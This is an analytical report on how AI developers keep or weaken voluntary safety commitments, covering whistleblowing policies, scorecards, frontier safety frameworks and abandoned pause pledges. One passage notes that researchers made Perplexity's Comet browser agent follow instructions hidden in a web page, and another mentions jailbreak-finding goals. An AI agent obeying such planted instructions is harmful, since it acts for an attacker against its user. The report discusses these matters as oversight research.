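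The law's influence is easier to see, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) names California's act and tells staff that they can report violations to the state attorney general's hotline. But AIWI found no commitment in the policy to some of what the act requires, namely monthly updates during an investigation and quarterly reports on whistleblowing for the company's officers and directors. OpenAI may do both in practice, and the act's duties apply even if the policy omits them.

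The policy also treats two kinds of report differently. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, in most cases, to give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For "AI safety concerns", such as a model's unsafe behaviour or gaps in testing, the compliance team asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

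This makes some sense, because many safety concerns are disagreements between reasonable people, not accusations of wrongdoing. Intentional violations of safety policies still count as misconduct. But the faster and more thorough procedure mostly covers problems that any company might have, while an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release gets the looser one. AIWI praised the new deadlines without mentioning this difference.

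### What the other companies had published

The institute's evidence for the 2026 index runs to 3 June, and any of these companies may have published more since. The table covers the six companies in AIWI's campaign. The last column gives the institute's score for the quality of each company's policy, based on 29 items such as protection for former employees and deadlines for investigations.

| Company | Public | Private | Quality (out of 10) |
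|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Broader whistleblowing policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Whistleblowing policy | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Whistleblowing policy | None identified | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Whistleblower policy, and AI procedures still in development | 4.7 |
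| xAI | Statement that staff can report imminent threats to government agencies | Whistleblowing policy | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | Whistleblowing policy | 0.5 |

Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing its policy because the institute also counted answers to its survey. The index includes those answers, so the rating made some details public. Counting survey answers also lets a company earn a good score by describing its policy to the institute without publishing the text.

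Small differences in these scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication although, according to OpenAI's policy, the company can reply to people through its Integrity Line without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer.

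### What each influence added

The press could expose the exit agreements that OpenAI wanted to keep private. Raters would have been unlikely to find them in public documents or survey answers. Journalists had insiders willing to talk and a story readers could easily understand. But the coverage was about OpenAI, so it gave Google or Mistral little reason to publish anything.

The institute used its index to put the question to companies that had not had a scandal, and to ask it again after the news had faded. Transformer also asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish their policies, and neither replied. Google DeepMind and Meta did answer the institute's survey, perhaps because the index would otherwise have shown a blank entry beside their grades.

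Experts could explain what a good policy contains. AIWI's reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. A reporter can see that a policy exists but may not notice that it offers no appeal or that its promises may not be legally enforceable. AIWI could also discuss such weaknesses privately with OpenAI, which would be harder for a newspaper.

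The press, ratings and experts also relied on one another. AIWI's press release used OpenAI's scandal as a warning to the rest of the industry, and Transformer's article on Anthropic's plans quoted AIWI at length. But only two of the six companies published a policy, and they were the two with the highest overall grades in the index. The combined pressure may work mainly on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

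### Publishing a policy and publishing its results

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates and how the company protects people who report. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, which could include the number of reports, their outcomes, the number of retaliation complaints and whether staff know about and trust the channel.

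The campaign asks for Level 1 as a minimum because outsiders cannot criticise a document they have not seen. But a policy at that level does not show whether anyone uses the channel. In AIWI's interviews, many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One said that even asking felt uncomfortable. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually distrustful, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

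A published policy also cannot show whether staff are safe from retaliation. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported inside their company, compared with 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. If the first figure held for all whistleblowers, those who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. This estimate is rough because successful whistleblowers may not be typical. Part of the difference may arise because an employer cannot punish someone it does not know about.

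The institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which had some of the lowest scores for policy quality. This does not show that their staff are treated well, because they may have had no safe way to complain. At Meta, the institute considered the written policy reasonable but thought the company's conduct undermined it. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

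No AI company had reached Level 2 by December 2025, according to AIWI. In the 2026 index, all nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, although the institute also gives a zero when it finds no information. Other industries are more open. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

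A company with few whistleblowing reports may have few problems, or its employees may be afraid to speak. AIWI also cites George Washington University research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines, perhaps because reports help managers fix problems early, or because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules. A high number of reports at an AI developer would therefore not necessarily indicate poor safety.

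If a developer received only three reports about dangerous models in a year, publishing the outcome of each could also reveal who made them. It could instead publish totals over several years, or let an outside evaluator examine the cases. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by informally telling METR how staff used its channel. It also promised in its December 2025 policy to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, but AIWI found no details of what those reviews would measure.

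## From a public promise to a working practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed a general explanation for gaps between published policies and daily work in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because other people expect them to, even when the rules fit badly with the work. An organisation would lose legitimacy if it abandoned such a rule, but would spend time and money following it closely. Many therefore keep the rule and let their staff carry on as before.

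Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling and thought it could last because few people look closely. Managers assume that staff act in good faith, and outsiders treat the existence of a safety department as evidence that someone is doing safety work.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) pointed out that a practice can also fail to achieve its purpose even when an organisation carries it out. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each of its major models can help with biological weapons. Skipping a model would break the promise, but the developer could also test them all with questions too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, which would keep the promise without making anyone safer. An auditor with access to the company's records could find a skipped test, but recognising a weak one takes someone who knows what a good test looks like.

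### Older voluntary standards

Many American factories have to report their toxic emissions whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

#### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerged in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one company's accident can harm a whole industry. Each company then wants the others to behave well, but may be tempted to leave the effort to them.

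The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to adopt the programme's codes of practice. In its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of the programme's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each factory's size and type of business. Members tended to pollute more than similar companies, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

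The comparison with non-members was essential because, without it, the association could have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that was happening anyway. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

The study is strong evidence that signing the codes was not enough. It doesn't prove that membership made companies worse, because heavy polluters may have joined to protect their reputations, and they may have had older factories that were harder to clean up.

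#### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a site's effects on the environment. A factory that follows it sets goals, assigns responsibilities and regularly reviews its progress, but the standard does not limit how much the factory may pollute. The factory has to pass an outside audit to get a certificate.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act and estimated that those with a certificate complied with the law better than they would have without one. Another of their papers, *Covenants with weak swords*, analysed emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others. Both studies allowed for each facility's past record and for the possibility that well-run facilities were more likely to seek a certificate.

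The "weak sword" in the title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. A certified factory has to satisfy an auditor but does not have to publish the audit, and the main penalty for failing is losing the certificate.

Other researchers have been less positive. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* describes a divided literature, with King and Lenox among the sceptics. It also notes that the vast majority of facilities that adopt an environmental management system, or parts of one, never have a third party certify it. Potoski and Prakash's results may not apply to those facilities.

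#### Quality management in hospitals

In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied more than 2,700 American hospitals that had adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own problems, while later ones more often copied the standard version. Hospitals that followed the standard version closely gained more legitimacy but less efficiency.

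Tolbert and Zucker had inferred a similar change among city governments from the timing of adoption. The hospital study is more direct because it examined what each hospital adopted and what followed. Many of its late adopters had carried out a programme that suited another hospital, so they had not necessarily broken any promise. A developer that copies a rival's safety framework could make the same mistake if the rival's danger thresholds do not fit the developer's own models.

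#### Across many programmes

Single studies can mislead, so Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) combined the results of earlier evaluations in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. On average, participants did not improve more than non-participants. Programmes in which companies monitored themselves had especially poor results. A meta-analysis inherits the weaknesses of the studies it combines, including the difficulty of comparing companies that chose to join with those that did not.

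### Audits, penalties and a regulator in the background

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later described what the more effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. They also give members a forum to negotiate new rules as the programme grows.

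The threat of regulation alone does not seem to be enough. Chemical companies had faced it since Bhopal, but Responsible Care's members still lagged. ISO 14001 added an outside audit and appears to have done better. This suggests that inspection can matter even when penalties are mild, as ISO 14001's were, perhaps because an audit forces managers to notice problems or because losing a certificate would upset customers.

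That conclusion is tentative because the two programmes differ in other ways. The trade association made its codes a condition of membership, so Responsible Care included companies with little interest in them. Factories apply for ISO 14001 by choice, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for how motivated their managers were.

By October 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle. King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He has an obvious interest in that account, but if it is right, the researchers' criticism did more than the original codes to make members accept outside checks.

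### What a model of AI commitments assumes about penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when promises change behaviour. In the model, two companies race to develop a powerful AI technology and win a large prize. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the company faster, but raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out the company's winnings.

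Suppose a careless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and p is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The prize is so large that the direct cost of precautions hardly matters. If the prize is worth 1 in a race at normal speed, each company can expect roughly the following:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless company | 1.5p | 0.75p |

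Two careful companies do better than two careless ones if 0.5 is greater than 0.75p, where p is the chance of avoiding disaster. This means a disaster risk above 33%. But companies in the model copy whichever strategy earns more, and carefulness tends to win out only if 0.5 + 0 is greater than 1.5p + 0.75p, which requires a disaster risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, companies usually end up careless, although both would do better if both were careful.

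Han and colleagues then let companies promise to be careful before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both companies make it. A company that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, while a company that never promised can take risks without penalty. In one version, the rival imposes the penalty and slows itself down by doing so. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union imposes it.

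These promises make companies careful more often in situations where they would otherwise race carelessly. When the risk is low, companies can still decline to promise and move fast, so the researchers prefer this arrangement to punishing all risk-taking. But some companies promise and then cheat if punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the offender.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that somebody knows when a company skips its precautions and that the penalty is severe. In the main examples, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful rival. Halving the penalty weakened the results in the range where it was most needed. By comparison, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and a fine of that size would hardly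 slow a large developer.

The model also includes only the companies' own gains and losses. In a disaster, the careless winner loses its prize but nobody else is hurt. If disasters also harmed the public, precautions would be worthwhile at risks far below 33%, and the freedom to stay outside the agreement would look much less attractive.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The model relies on penalties and monitoring, but the commitments had no penalties and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

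*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, which makes it hard to decide, for example, whether a company has done enough to "protect children".

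The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies describe what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
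| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Every company got a point for belonging to a US government consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
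| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | The lower figure gives Palantir zero, the higher one gives it full marks |

Wang and colleagues report two different average scores for the security of model weights. The summary of their paper gives 17% and lists the software company Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. Their detailed results give 22.9%, which is the average only if Palantir met all three indicators. Security is the lowest-scoring commitment either way, and the difference hardly affects the overall average.

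Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Size, resources and existing safety teams probably explain more of this gap than the date of signing does. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group.

#### Why the scores may be too low or too high

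A company could have kept a commitment without earning the point, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer that describes in detail how it protects its model weights may help a thief, and one that shares threat information with a government may not be allowed to say so. Companies also remove old documents from their websites or move them to places where researchers will not find them. The low score for security is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, although Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company managed to disclose something on each indicator.

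Some scores may instead be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company could also earn a point for a published statement without evidence that its staff followed it.

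Companies' own accounts of their progress were even more generous. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but did not say that its reward scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, although Wang and colleagues gave points for sharing only when the information went beyond what was already public.

#### The missing baseline

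Even accurate scores could not show that the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Its full marks for red-teaming may therefore partly reflect an existing practice.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices suited the commitments better. Responsible Care shows that looking only at members can be misleading. A researcher could apply the 30 indicators to documents from the first half of 2023, and to similar companies that never signed. If signatories improved more than non-signatories, the commitments would be a more plausible cause. The comparison would still be imperfect because the White House approached the most prominent companies, which also faced the most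 pressure from journalists and legislators.

### The quality of frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are public, so researchers can judge their promises in detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored each of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

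Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. G42 followed with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet, so the scores measure how far the companies are from mature industries and should not be read as exam marks.

The estimate that a company could reach 54% combines the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. The assessment has four equally weighted parts.

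| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (security and safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk (what level is acceptable) | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and nuclear operators. Only G42's framework, for example, set up a dedicated management committee for AI risk. The low ceiling for analysing risk suggests that companies have less to copy there, because nobody has worked out how to define an acceptable risk from a frontier model precisely enough for others to check.

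The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Scoring involved judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion favours scores where the researchers were a little generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. The researchers note that such companies may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which ranked third.

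As with SaferAI's earlier ratings, a company could raise its score just by rewriting its framework, much as the late-adopting hospitals gained legitimacy. The assessment measures whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could get credit for committing to an annual audit and then choose an auditor who knows little about AI.

Developers can also allow more than their frameworks promise. Anthropic's 2025 framework, like the other eleven, did not promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But in October 2026 Anthropic accepted terms that let METR publicly dispute the company's redactions.

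### Did developers follow their frameworks?

SaferAI's researchers did not check compliance, but they mention one apparent failure. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing its test results. The framework was still a draft, so xAI might have argued that the commitment was not yet in force.

The checks in 2026 were partial. OpenAI assessed Astra against its framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, but it ran the assessment and reported the result itself. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Such reviews can show whether the company's reasoning is sound, but they do not audit every clause in its policy. The evaluators OpenAI named in November had only just begun their assignments.

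Some frameworks provide for broader checks. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could reveal that the company had skipped a test, but could miss flaws in the tests it ran. Stein-Perlman raised the problem of flawed tests in a June 2025 post on *AI Lab Watch*, arguing that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims.

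Outsiders could check some promises without special access if companies published the dates of their tests. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months. A missing date would be as easy to spot as a missing model card. NVIDIA's promise of regular safety drills is harder to check, because only its employees would know whether a drill took place.

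### Certificates for AI management

Most businesses that build or use AI will never write a frontier safety framework. The closest equivalent for them is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It asks an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep reviewing how well its controls work. An independent auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

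ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same general design as ISO 14001, so the environmental studies offer some reason for optimism. An outside auditor checks records and can withhold a certificate, which goes further than anything the White House commitments required. But the auditor certifies a management system, not a model, so a company could have well-organised procedures and still choose tests that miss a dangerous ability. The company can also limit the certificate to certain products, so customers need to check what it covers.

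Nobody has yet compared certified and uncertified AI companies the way Potoski and Prakash compared factories. Without data equivalent to the factories' emissions, researchers would probably find only that certified companies have better documents, which is close to what the certificate requires.

### Safety information about AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as booking travel or updating customer records, with little human involvement. Many come from companies that build on another developer's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records what the makers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025.

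The index has eight safety entries for each agent, 240 in total, and the researchers found no public information for 135. Agents for businesses had the highest share of gaps (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with information in all eight entries. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in just one.

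General assurances were much more common than test results. All but five of the agents had at least one documented compliance standard, and 15 referred to an AI safety framework, but only five disclosed any results from internal safety tests. The compliance figure does not show how far the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has spread, because Staufer and colleagues count it together with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mainly concern data security.

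The 15 agents with a framework represent fewer than 15 companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made ten of the 30 agents. The AI Agent Index also defines a framework broadly. Its *Gemini* entry lists Google's app guidelines and its general AI principles.

System cards for specific agents had hardly spread. Only four agents had one, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The AI Agent Index (2025) website reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

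These figures have the same weakness as the White House scores, because a company may test its agent without disclosing it. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but the researchers warn that these companies may comply without documenting it publicly.

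Even an entry that contains information can cover less than it appears to. The Gemini entry describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but they were done on the underlying Gemini 2.5 Pro model. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

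Testing the model is useful, and a small company that builds on a well-tested one benefits from testing it could not afford to do itself. But an agent can fail in ways that the model alone cannot, because it has tools and acts on what it reads. In 2025 security researchers found that they could make Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, follow instructions hidden in a web page. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

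## How practices are kept, weakened or written into law

A developer can follow a safety practice for years and then drop it. Organisations tend to drop a practice when it becomes more expensive, rivals do not adopt it, the people who argued for it leave, or the results disappoint. A law can make a practice harder to drop, but so far lawmakers have mostly written into law the practices that produce documents.

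### Why organisations abandon practices

Anthropic gave several of these reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

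The danger thresholds had also not produced the clear warnings that Anthropic had hoped could persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which did not prove that they were dangerous but meant that Anthropic could not argue they were safe. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

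The effect of early advocates leaving is harder to show. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. People who inherit a promise may feel less bound by it, but those who made it might not have kept it either.

A practice is more likely to survive if it helps a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates may praise a practice to show Anthropic that they fit in, and rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

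#### Stock analysts who followed the crowd

How long an organisation keeps a practice may also depend on how it came to adopt it. Hayagreeva Rao, Henrich Greve and Gerald Davis (2001) tested this in *Fool's Gold*, a study of Wall Street analysts, who research companies and forecast their profits. An analyst can't easily tell in advance which companies will be worth researching, so they use other analysts' choices as a clue. Rao and colleagues call this "social proof".

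One study tracked when stock analysts started and stopped covering companies on the Nasdaq National Market. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company when their peers had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were later more likely than other analysts to drop it. Following peers may not fully explain the disappointment, since a company that attracts many analysts may already be near its peak.

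If developers behave like analysts, the companies that published safety frameworks in the rush before the Paris summit should be the first to neglect them. The retreats that reviewers have criticised most include those by the three pioneers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these companies also receive the most scrutiny, so this is a poor test of the theory. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so few seem to have given theirs up altogether. A better test would be to check in a few years which of the February 2025 adopters still revise their frameworks and test their models as promised.

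### Pledges to pause at danger thresholds

In December 2025, eight of the 12 frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting a model's development, and nine set conditions for halting its deployment. Six had both, and only Cohere's had neither.

These totals make the pledges look more secure than they were, because a checklist can show that a clause exists without showing that the company has weakened it. The totals include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had both already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did.

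| Company | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with an exception if rivals lacked similar ones | From February 2026, a promise to delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | From December 2023, no further development of a model still rated "critical" after safeguards, and no release of one still rated above "medium" | From April 2025, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
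| Google DeepMind | From May 2024, a hold on development or deployment, or other protective steps, if safeguards were not ready in time | From February 2025, a warning that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | From February 2025, a halt to development at the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk | Weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

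#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. There was an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

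Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

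The policy does not promise a delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic's case against pausing alone is strongest in that situation, but that is also when outsiders would most want somebody to stop.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. The old policy began with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did not match them. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if Anthropic is well ahead.

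#### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost". Karnofsky defended version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment.

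A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered conversations with Anthropic employees differently. The commenter recalled the employees saying that the company might revise the policy as it learned more, which is different from saying that it would follow the policy only if others did.

Because of the exception, the old pledge was never unconditional. But the main text called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a reader could reasonably read that as unconditional. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

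They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the third option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

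They identified two drawbacks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible public warning, while a report in which the company admits a high risk and defends releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise without the new disclosures that came with it.

#### Goals that the company grades itself

The new disclosures are Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public goals. Anthropic describes the goals as non-binding and grades its own progress toward them.

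In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to find jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with reward programmes that ran from April to September.

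Anthropic says it met this specific goal early, and an outsider could check that if the company shared the results. But Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Some goals are also easier to meet than they sound. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy's web page that it had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which only required it to start them, though it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

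#### The other three companies

OpenAI attached conditions to its competitor clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If OpenAI keeps these promises, outsiders will know when it has used the clause, although OpenAI would still decide whether to use it.

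Google DeepMind argued in February 2025 that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant companies apply them, and it presented these as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic made a very similar argument a year later, though its wider exception dates from October 2024, before either argument. The similarity could be a sign of imitation, but the companies face the same competitors and could have reached the same reasoning separately.

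Meta's case is the least clear. The institute lists Meta among the four companies that weakened or voided their pledges. But it asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes, while its recommendations for Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits.

### Did outside pressure slow the retreat?

News of Anthropic's change reached well beyond the specialist press, as PC Gamer's article shows. That coverage could not have stopped the change, because Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Under the policy, Anthropic only has to share a new version on or before its effective date. A month's notice would give staff, journalists and experts a chance to object before a new version took effect.

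Fear of bad publicity might have delayed or softened the decision. Testing this would require drafts from inside the company. Counting articles before and after February 2026 would mostly show that journalists write more about a pledge when a company abandons it.

The grades in the AI Safety Index do not show a consistent penalty either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge and kept both its C+ and first place. Google DeepMind stayed at C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Only OpenAI fell, from C+ to C.

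OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its score may have fallen very little. Its competitor clause dates from April 2025, months before the winter edition, so the clause alone is unlikely to explain its lower grade the following summer.

These grades cannot show whether the index restrained any company. Reviewers graded six domains, so a company could offset a weaker pledge with better testing or disclosure. All the leading developers were rated, so there is no similar unrated company to compare them with. The index may have prevented larger retreats or made no difference. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey behind the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the number of companies that took part. Five of nine companies took part in 2026, the same number that Cumming reported the previous winter.

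#### What changed after the criticism

Anthropic made several smaller changes in the months after February. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not restore the promise. It credited readers with noticing that the wording was unclear.

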